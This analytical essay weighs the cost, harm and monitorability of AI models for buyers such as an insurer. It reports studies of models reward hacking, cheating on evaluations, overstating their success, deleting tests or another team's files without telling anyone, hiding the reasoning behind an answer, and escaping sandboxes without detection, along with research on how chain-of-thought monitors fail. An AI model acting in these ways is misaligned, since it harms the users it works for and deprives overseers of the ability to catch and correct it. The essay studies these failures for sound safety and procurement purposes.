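Frequent checks are expensive, but with rare ones the firm may spend a lot on a bad source before finding out. With n sources, a price k per check and a training cost C for someone who already knew the biases, the part of Gupta and Li's cost limit that depends on B is proportional to

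nB + kC/B.

The first term is the money that bad sources can waste before a check catches them, and the second is the cost of the checks. The sum is smallest when B = √(kC/n). With nine sources, $1 per check and C at about $72, B should be about $2.80. In the experiment with 10% of the data missing, the cheapest budget was $1.40. With 20% and 40% missing, the cheapest budgets were about twice what the formula gave. The formula is a reasonable starting point, but a firm would have to guess C before using it.

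The trusted check in these experiments was exact because it used the complete data. A firm would have to build its own check from a sample of rows that people had verified. If the sample were small, the check could pass a biased source or remove a good one, so the firm would also have to decide how much to spend on making each check reliable.

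## Why capability is not fidelity

In Gupta and Li's experiments, the worst a biased source could do was supply bad numbers until a check caught it. An AI system that can send messages, move money or run programs can do damage before anyone checks its work. The expected-utility rule has to count that damage, and the comparison with engineering models helps little with this.

The comparison treats a cheap AI model like a rough simulation and a strong one like a detailed simulation. In both fields, the more expensive option is usually more accurate. For safety, it doesn't follow that a less capable AI system is a reasonable choice, as the single mass on a spring was for the vibration rig, or that a stronger system must be at least as safe because it makes fewer mistakes. Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches one system on a stated quantity, while capability is the range and difficulty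 of tasks an AI system can carry out, including harmful ones. The analogy between them fails in four ways.

### No single target

Kamariotis and Chatzi could score each model of their rig against one measured curve, but a general-purpose AI system has no such curve. A researcher could measure how closely a language model reproduces the text it was trained on. An insurer, though, needs the correct figures for a claim rather than a typical sentence about one, and it may later need a polite letter or a repaired web page.

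The analogy between capability and fidelity holds for a single narrow job. Every claim file has correct figures, for example, so the share a model gets right works much like a measure of fidelity. The analogy fails for jobs with no correct output, such as negotiating a contract, and for general scores. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder a 44 and Muse Ember a 36, but these scores don't measure distance from a single reference, and different tests could widen or close the gap between them.

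### Acting as well as predicting

A bridge simulation that underestimates the wind does no harm until an engineer relies on it, and the engineer can add a safety margin or ignore the result. An AI agent, a model with tools that let it act, may act on its error before anyone can correct it. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

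An accuracy score does not account for an act like this. In the rule's notation, the user's action is still "use model i", but the unknown state of the world, θ, must now include what the model will do with its access.

Some simulations also act on the world. If an engineer connects one to the valves of a chemical plant, the resulting system can do damage by itself. A language model that only drafts letters for a clerk to check is closer to the bridge simulation. The important difference is whether a person checks the output before it takes effect.

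### More ability to do harm

When a low-fidelity model goes wrong, its output differs from the truth, and a more accurate model would reduce the difference. A capable system can be misused without making such an error. If a criminal tells an AI system to break into a company's network and it succeeds, the result would count as correct on a test of hacking skill. Making the system more accurate makes the break-in more likely to succeed. The same skill also lets a security team find and repair flaws in the network, so greater ability increases both the good and the damage a system can do.

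Developers can sometimes reduce one dangerous skill in a model without giving up its other skills. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement. A buyer worried about one kind of misuse may therefore not need a model that is weaker at everything, but the reduction in a dangerous skill can be small compared with the gain between model generations.

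### Conduct depends on training

Developers train AI systems in how to behave as well as in how to do tasks, and two equally capable systems can respond differently to the same opportunity to cheat. A simulation of a spring, by contrast, has no behavior to judge apart from its accuracy.

Training can unintentionally encourage reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned classic safety puzzles into text to compare the reward a language model collects with the behaviour the designer wanted. Training on the reward widened the gap between the two in models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The paper *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks for studying whether training on one kind of cheating leads to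 other kinds. Models given further training on nearly harmless cheating also became more likely to cheat where it would do serious harm.

### The harm term

The user can bring these differences into the calculation by subtracting a harm term, the expected damage from a system's wrong or unauthorised acts:

U = predictive reward − λ × cost − harm term,

where

harm term = rate of such acts × damage each can do × chance that nobody stops it in time.

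Suppose the insurer lets its model make payments and edit customer records as well as read files. For a file with handwriting in the margins, the strong model was ahead by $6 to $5. The other numbers here are invented:

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward − cost | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| Unauthorised acts per file | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Damage per act | $100 | $800 |
| Chance that nobody stops it | 0.3 | 0.5 |
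| Harm term | $0.60 | $4.00 |
| Utility | $4.40 | $2.00 |

The strong model oversteps half as often, but it can do more with the insurer's systems and is harder to catch, so the cheap model is now the better choice. If better training reduced the strong model's rate to one overstep in 1,000 files without changing its capability or price, its harm term would fall to 40 cents and it would lead again, at $5.60 to the cheap model's $4.40.

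The harm term should leave out anything the price of error already covers. If the insurer's price of error includes overpaid claims, adding them to the harm term would count them twice.

Multiplying three averages can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all unauthorised acts would each do $10 of damage but somebody always stops them, while the other half would each do $1,000 of damage and nobody stops them. The average damage is $505 and the average chance of going unstopped is 0.5, so multiplying them gives $252.50 per act, but the true figure is $500. The insurer can avoid this by calculating a separate product for each kind of act and adding the results.

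Capability can affect all three factors, but it doesn't fully determine any of them. The rate also depends on the system's training, instructions and surroundings. The damage also depends on what the system has access to, and the chance of stopping an act also depends on the people and programs that watch the system.

### How often models cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published measurements of how often models cheat in July 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it reaches a goal by a shortcut that the task was not meant to permit and that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. The label doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

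In each hacking test, the model had to break into a simulated computer system within set limits and find a hidden "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A second language model then read the record of each run, including all the tested model's actions and any available reasoning, and marked any cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had identified. The monitor can still miss some cheating, so AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

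The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, each from 475 runs:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of training, including training in conduct, have a large influence on how often a model cheats. Five models are too few to rule out a trend. The differences between models from the same developer are small enough to be due to chance. If the runs were independent, the 2.7-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would have a margin of error of about four points. The difference between developers is clearer. OpenAI's three models together cheated in 12.7%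 of runs and Anthropic's two in 8.4%, which fits AISI's explanation but doesn't prove it.

Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. AISI had set up one test wrongly, which made it unsolvable. The model taking that test wrote a program and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

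When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything before these actions. In other runs, a model considered in writing whether a step would be cheating and then took it. These findings matter for a model's monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe.

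Some of the models' answers may have reflected a real misunderstanding of the rules, as AISI acknowledges. A small experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows that wording can matter a lot. Hoang told GPT-6 Astra that the test measured its ability to play chess and left a chess program available. The model used the program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out from its own knowledge and reasoning. The model read the file and did not use the program in any of five games. Five games is a small sample, but a drop from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is unlikely to be chance.

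How often a model cheats also depends on what it has seen others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

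Vaid changed only what the agents saw, so differences in ability can't explain the results. This makes them stronger evidence than a comparison between finished models, which differ in many ways at once. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, so a firm should not assume that its agents overstep independently. A rate of overstepping measured on one agent working alone could be much too low for a team that shares messages.

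*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. Agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set of tests. At these rates, a firm with 1,000 such sessions a day could expect about 20 a day with each problem.

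Capability may still play a part. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this newer model took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The absence of a trend in one set of tests therefore doesn't guarantee that there is none for other kinds of act.

### Do cheaper models cheat more?

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It has been run on 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

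Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

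The results include these:

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Among Google's models, the low-cost Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats more than the Gemini 4 models and has the worst score of all 20 models. Its low price could explain the gap, but so could its age and training, since it is a generation older. It is not a weak model. Plumb (2026) reports in *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* that Google's chief executive said it beat many large models on a coding test at far lower cost.

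The other two ranges don't show the pattern. Sol, the cheaper of the two OpenAI models, cheated only 0.3 points more often than Astra. That difference means little because the scores are so uncertain. Faisal notes that the confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Fable 5.2 is more capable than Opus 5.5, but the two cheated equally often. Opus 5.5 differed more from its predecessor, Opus 5, which cheated more than three times as often. Price is thus a poor guide to how often a model cheats, as it was to the quality of the data that Gupta and Li bought.

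A low score on cheating doesn't carry over to every kind of harm either, so a buyer needs a separate rate for each kind of act. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of this. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material, which made Kimi less useful to criminals who ask it for help, but outsiders could still hijack it easily.

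Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers, so someone buying a model has some reason to confirm its results elsewhere. Its rates aren't comparable with AISI's, because AISI gave models hacking exercises while Gray Swan gave them ordinary work. So GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% on one test and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% on the other don't show that OpenAI's models improved.

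### A small and a large model from one developer

Anthropic publishes safety results for its small and large models side by side. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for Claude Haiku 5.5, its latest small model, Haiku 4.5, which it replaced, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
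| Refused harmful coding requests | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Refused harmful tasks when operating a computer | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |

The prompt injection figures come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with AISI and a US government centre. Anthropic ran the tests without the protections it adds to its products, so the figures measure the models alone.

Suppose one job in 1,000 exposes the model to an attacker who makes 15 attempts, a successful attack costs the firm $10,000, and nobody stops it. With attack success rates of 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% for Opus 5.5, the harm term is 0.001 × 0.071 × $10,000 = 71 cents per job for Haiku and 10 cents for Opus. On these assumptions, it would be worth paying up to 61 cents more per job for Opus, even if both models do the work equally well.

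The success rate of attacks varies widely around the average, depending on how the model is used. Attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 0.2% of the time when it was writing code, but 24.4% of the time when it was operating a computer through its screen. The same calculation gives 2 cents per job for coding and $2.44 for operating a computer. The risk of attack would therefore give a firm almost no reason to pay for the larger model if it wanted a coding agent, but a good reason if it wanted an agent to fill in web forms.

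On a test of covert harmful side tasks, by contrast, Haiku, the smaller model, succeeded far less often than Opus. Which model is safer therefore depends on whether a firm mainly fears outside attackers, which is a reason to choose Opus, or misconduct by the model itself, which is a reason to choose Haiku.

Training made more difference to prompt injection resistance between the two generations of Haiku than size did between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The success rate of prompt injection fell by 76 points from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, and the remaining gap to Opus 5.5 is about six points. In a separate test with 54 scenarios, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models succeeded in 58% of its attempts on coding tasks against Haiku 4.5 and in fewer than one in 1,000 against Haiku 5.5. That rate may rise once attackers train against Haiku 5.5 itself.

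Results are equally mixed for Claude Sonnet 5.5, sold by Anthropic as a faster and cheaper complement to Opus 5.5. Opus did better on most of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work it hadn't done. Sonnet more often stuck to what it believed under pressure from a user or its instructions to say otherwise, and it was slightly less likely to use an answer it had found without telling the user it had done so.

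### Damage and the chance of stopping it

These tests mostly measure how often a model misbehaves or how often an attack succeeds. They don't measure how much harm each act does, and a few severe acts can account for most of the total harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. A language model classified 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Suppose a negligible incident costs nothing, a minor one $100, a significant one $2,000 and a severe one $100,000. The average incident then costs about $3,780, and severe incidents account for about 90% of that.

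The shares are unreliable because nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about an agent that wiped a disk than about one that skipped a test. But the calculation still shows that the severity of unauthorised acts matters as much as it did for wrong diagnoses.

AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. Restricting a model's access limits the damage it can do, however capable it is. If the insurer capped the loss from any single act at $50, the strong model's harm term would fall from $4.00 to 0.01 × $50 × 0.5 = 25 cents, and the cheap model's from 60 cents to 30 cents. The strong model would then be worth $5.75 and the cheap one $4.70. A person would have to approve every larger payment, and the insurer should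 subtract the cost of those approvals from both values.

The chance of stopping an act depends just as much on the surroundings. AISI's systems withstood the model's attempt to break in because their builders had made them secure, and a weaker network might have let the same model in. A reviewer who reads an agent's record at the end of the week may find every unauthorised payment too late to recover any of the money, so the insurer should count only the acts it would catch before they do damage.

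## What it is worth to be able to inspect a model

A model's inspectability is how well people or tools can find out what it is doing and why. A reviewer has to notice an unauthorised payment before stopping it, so the owner of a more inspectable model would stop more of its bad acts in time. If a weaker model were also easier to inspect, this benefit might make up for its extra mistakes. People use "inspectability" for at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

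### Reading the model, its internals or its reasoning

A few models are simple enough for a person to read in full. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) gives one that predicts whether the police will arrest somebody again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A defendant's lawyer can apply these rules by hand, see which one counted against the client, and check the facts behind it.

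Nobody can inspect a language model by reading its parameters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is small by current standards, but reading them at one per second would take more than 47 years, and the reader would still not know what the model would do with a claim file.

Researchers can study a model's activations, the intermediate results of the arithmetic that produces each token. For example, they can train a small program called a probe to recognise activations that tend to accompany false statements. With tools like this, they can explain some of what happens inside a model, but far from all of it.

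People can also read a reasoning model's chain of thought, which is its written intermediate work. There is usually too much of it for people to check, so a second language model monitors it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend investing in this monitoring because the text may reveal an intention to misbehave. They also warn that it misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make it less useful.

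### The argument for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant parole, people should use a readable model wherever one performs as well as a "black box", a model that is secret or too complicated to follow. The usual alternative is to keep the black box and add an explanation of each result. Rudin objects that the explanation is itself a second, simpler model. If it always agreed with the black box, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees in nine cases out of ten misdescribes the black box in the tenth, and the person affected can't tell whether the explanation is right in their case.

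For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of offences, Rudin disputes the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. On records from Florida, the three rules above were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use and that may draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin reasons that a dataset often allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and that some of them are likely to be simple. This is a reason to search for a simple model, but we can only know that a good one exists for a given job by finding and testing it.

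If the readable model is just as accurate and costs no more, the expected-utility rule leads to the choice Rudin recommends, because people can catch more of the readable model's errors. If it is less accurate, the user has to weigh the extra errors it makes against the extra errors people catch.

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that tested accuracy can matter more than understanding. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked, so they prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

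Being able to read a model also doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. People who could see a formula with only two inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the formula's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual flat, perhaps because the details distracted them. The lawyer in Rudin's example has a strong motive to look for errors, so this doesn't refute her argument, but someone should measure how many errors a readable model's users catch.

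A short list of rules can't pull figures out of a handwritten letter, so the insurer still needs a language model for that. It could use the model to extract the figures, then apply a readable list of rules to decide whether to pay. Its staff could check each decision against the rules, but they would have to go back to the letter to check the figures.

### The value of checking one task

To put a price on inspection, the user can compare the expected loss per task with and without it. The calculation needs six numbers:

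- q, the share of tasks in which the model does something bad
- d, the chance that the check detects the bad act in time to stop it
- L, the loss that stopping it averts
- f, the share of harmless tasks that the check wrongly stops
- s, the cost of each needless stop
- k, the cost of reviewing a task

Without a check, the expected loss is qL. With one, the user still loses q(1 − d)L to the acts that get through, and also pays (1 − q)fs for needless stops and k for the review. The difference is

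value of inspection = q·d·L − (1 − q)·f·s − k.

Suppose one task in 1,000 includes a bad act that would cost $100,000. A review costs $1 per task, catches 80% of the bad acts, and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless tasks at $20 each. The review is then worth 0.001 × 0.8 × $100,000 − 0.999 × 0.01 × $20 − $1 = $80 − $0.20 − $1, or about $79 per task. At that loss per bad act, the review would break even if about one task in 67,000 included one. If each bad act cost only $100, the first term would be 8 cents and the review would lose $1.12 per task.

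The formula shows whether a given model is worth checking. It is no use for choosing between models, because checking is worth more when a model behaves worse. If q doubled, the check would be worth about $159 per task, but the user would be worse off because the check would miss twice as many bad acts.

To choose between two models, the user should compare the damage that remains after checking. If the check catches 80% of one model's bad acts and 60% of the other's, and the other numbers are the same as before, the remaining damage is $20 per task for the first model and $40 for the second. The user should be willing to pay up to $20 more per task for the model that is easier to check. But if the second model misbehaved half as often, its remaining damage would also be $20, and the user would have no reason to pay extra for the first.

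### Measuring how well a monitor works

Both d and f depend on the monitor as well as on the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a set of tests that estimate them for written reasoning. It contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three kinds:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint to the question. The monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
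- In a process test, the model gets a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of certain theorems. The monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can measure some property of the result directly, such as whether a program cheats its own tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the model's reasoning or actions.

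The score is the monitor's true positive rate (the share of real cases it detects) multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of other cases it correctly lets pass), or d × (1 − f) in the notation above. A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that always or never raises the alarm scores 0, and one that raises it at random half the time scores 0.25.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors given only the model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, with some weak spots. Scores were very low on a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

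Monitoring of this kind works only if a person can follow the model's written reasoning and the text contains everything they would need to reach the same answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) call these two properties legibility and coverage in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Several leading models did well on both when working on hard problems. Emmons and colleagues add that their method measures how a model reasons by default, so developers still need separate tests with models that are trying to evade the monitor.

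### The monitorability tax

OpenAI also tested whether larger models are harder to monitor. They might be, because a larger model does more arithmetic for each token, so it can do more of its thinking in its activations and less in writing. But a small model may be worse at using written reasoning, which could make that reasoning less informative.

To find out which effect is stronger, OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest of which used about a hundred times as much compute as the smallest in pretraining, the initial training on text. It then trained every model further on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. OpenAI ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and measured its capability as its average pass rate on three standard tests of those subjects. It could then compare the monitorability of different models at the same capability.

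In general, a smaller model at higher effort could roughly match the capability of a larger model at low effort, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. But the smaller model had to write many more tokens, so it used more computing in total. With that much computing, the user could instead run the larger model at higher effort, which would make it slightly more capable than the smaller model but much harder to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawback of choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax", by which it means the extra computing in one place and the lost capability in another. A buyer should count both.

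In the insurer's first example, the less capable model was cheaper. Here the smaller model costs more to run for the same quality of work, so someone who wants a model they can inspect may have to choose a different one from someone who wants a cheap model.

An example with invented prices shows when the tax is worth paying. A large model at low effort costs 30 cents per task and is wrong 5% of the time. A smaller model at high effort costs 60 cents and is wrong 6% of the time. Each error costs $10, so the tax for using the smaller model is 30 cents in running costs plus 10 cents in extra errors, or 40 cents per task. The monitor catches 80% of the smaller model's bad acts, compared with 70% of the large model's. If one task in 1,000 includes a bad act, the better monitoring is worth $10 per task when each bad act costs $100,000 and 10 cents when each costs $1,000. The tax is therefore worth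 paying when a bad act costs more than $4,000. If the smaller model also took a minute longer per task and waiting cost $30 an hour, the tax would rise to 90 cents and the break-even loss to $9,000.

The experiment has several weaknesses. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance differences between runs could account for part of the pattern, and possibly for the medium-sized model being well off the trend. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training tasks, and the smaller models might have fallen further behind on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also didn't count waiting time, although a model that writes more usually takes longer.

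A user can also improve monitoring without changing models. OpenAI found that more capable monitors generally did better, and so did monitors that were given more reasoning effort, especially when they could read the model's chain of thought. Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped. This improvement came mainly from the new reasoning the model wrote before replying, and was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply. Follow-up questions add no expense on tasks that don't need a second look. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary, but the insurer should compare the price of a better monitor with the monitorability tax before paying it.

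### Equal scores, unequal value

The score that OpenAI uses gives the true positive and true negative rates equal weight. In practice their importance depends on how common bad acts are and how much damage they do. Here are two invented monitors with the same score, when a bad act costs $100,000, a needless stop costs $20 and a review costs $1:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad acts detected | 90% | 80% |
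| Harmless tasks stopped | 20% | 10% |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Value per task, 1 bad act in 1,000 | $85 | $77 |
| Value per task, 1 bad act in 10,000 | $4 | $5 |

Monitor A is worth more when there is more than about one bad act per 5,000 tasks, because it catches more of them. Below that rate, monitor B is worth more, because a monitor then mostly stops harmless work and B stops half as much of it.

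When bad acts are rare, alarms are also hard to take seriously because nearly all of them are false. In a million tasks with 100 bad acts, monitor B would raise 80 correct alarms and 99,990 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,250 would be real. A reviewer who has dismissed a thousand false alarms may well dismiss a real one too, which would make d lower than it was in the test.

A buyer therefore needs the two rates separately. OpenAI has made them easier to obtain by releasing most of the test datasets and the code for calculating the score, along with a way to reduce the effect of noise in the intervention tests (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). The insurer would still need its own estimate of q, since tests designed to contain plenty of bad acts don't show how often such acts happen at work.

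### Is a weaker model easier to monitor?

The OpenAI experiment supports a claim only about models from one family at matched capability. It doesn't show that any weak model is easier to monitor than any strong one. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) used the same score as OpenAI to repeatedly test two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, during training that rewards correct answers.

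The study found only a weak link between capability and monitorability, and it varied by model and subject. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, better performance went with better monitorability in mathematics but often with worse monitorability in other subjects. For the larger model, the link was negative in mathematics and positive in coding. Most of the gains in monitorability came in the first 300 of 800 training steps, while capability usually kept rising after that.

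Models trained to follow instructions, alone or alongside other subjects, usually reached the highest scores. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.54 and the smaller one at 0.42 when trained on a mixture that left out instruction following. When Xiong and colleagues shortened that training slightly and then added 600 steps of instruction-following training, the peaks rose to 0.64 and 0.57. Some of that rise may be due to the longer training overall.

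The smaller model had the lower peak in each of these comparisons, so a buyer who assumed it would be easier to monitor would have been wrong. This doesn't show that small models are harder to monitor, because the two models come from different developers and differ in more than size.

Both results can be right, because Xiong and colleagues compared stages in the training of a single model, whereas OpenAI compared models of different sizes at the same capability. OpenAI's finding makes a smaller model at higher effort worth considering, but that model still needs to be tested, given what Xiong and colleagues found.

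Developers may also be able to train a capable model to be easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. This stage doesn't involve a monitor, so the model gets no direct practice in evading one. Monitorability improved in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, such as earlier training that had shortened it. The method also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. If it works on the largest models, buyers could get a model that is easier to monitor without giving up capability. Until then, accepting the monitorability tax may be more practical.

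### How monitoring is changing

Newer models may be weakening the evidence that monitors rely on. *Loss of Oversight*, published by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues in May 2026, reviews methods for overseeing AI systems and draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and other organisations. UK AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that current methods largely work well but depend on features that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to recognise tests. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. The experts disagreed about several, including whether developers will switch to designs that reason entirely in activations. In a personal comment, Taylor called present oversight "pretty decent" and said people can usually catch AI systems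 that deliberately do bad things.

The institute sounded more worried by December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

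A monitor that reads the chain of thought cannot check reasoning that a model doesn't write down. A weaker model is therefore easier to monitor on problems that it has to work through in writing but that a stronger model can solve without writing out its reasoning. This advantage disappears on easy tasks, because both models can do them without much written reasoning. Reading a plain claim file is probably one of these tasks.

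The institute also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor in this test saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, as 凤凰网科技 reports, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. A newer model, which the institute identified only by a code name, escaped undetected in 32% of attempts, so the rate didn't rise with every new model. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

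OpenAI expects the decline to continue, with more intelligent models becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures, which it calls imperfect: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes there. Better text prediction and some design changes improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could both increase control. A year earlier, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability in two of its large training runs. Both findings can be true, because a model may be able to control its reasoning without using that ability to hide anything.

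The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models which predict text better can also do more without writing their reasoning down. Developers make models more capable partly by improving their text prediction, so if the pattern holds, buyers of the newest model will often get one whose written reasoning reveals less.

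### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the model it replaced, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran both models through an updated version of the December 2025 tests, with Sol as the monitor. Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. At medium effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and it scored lower in almost every environment. In several environments, the gap largely closed when both models wrote longer chains of thought. A user could therefore recover part of the loss by running Astra at higher effort, but would have to pay for the extra tokens, which is another form of the monitorability tax.

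In two environments, longer reasoning didn't close the gap. One tests whether a patient's opinion influences a model's answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent of the opinion.

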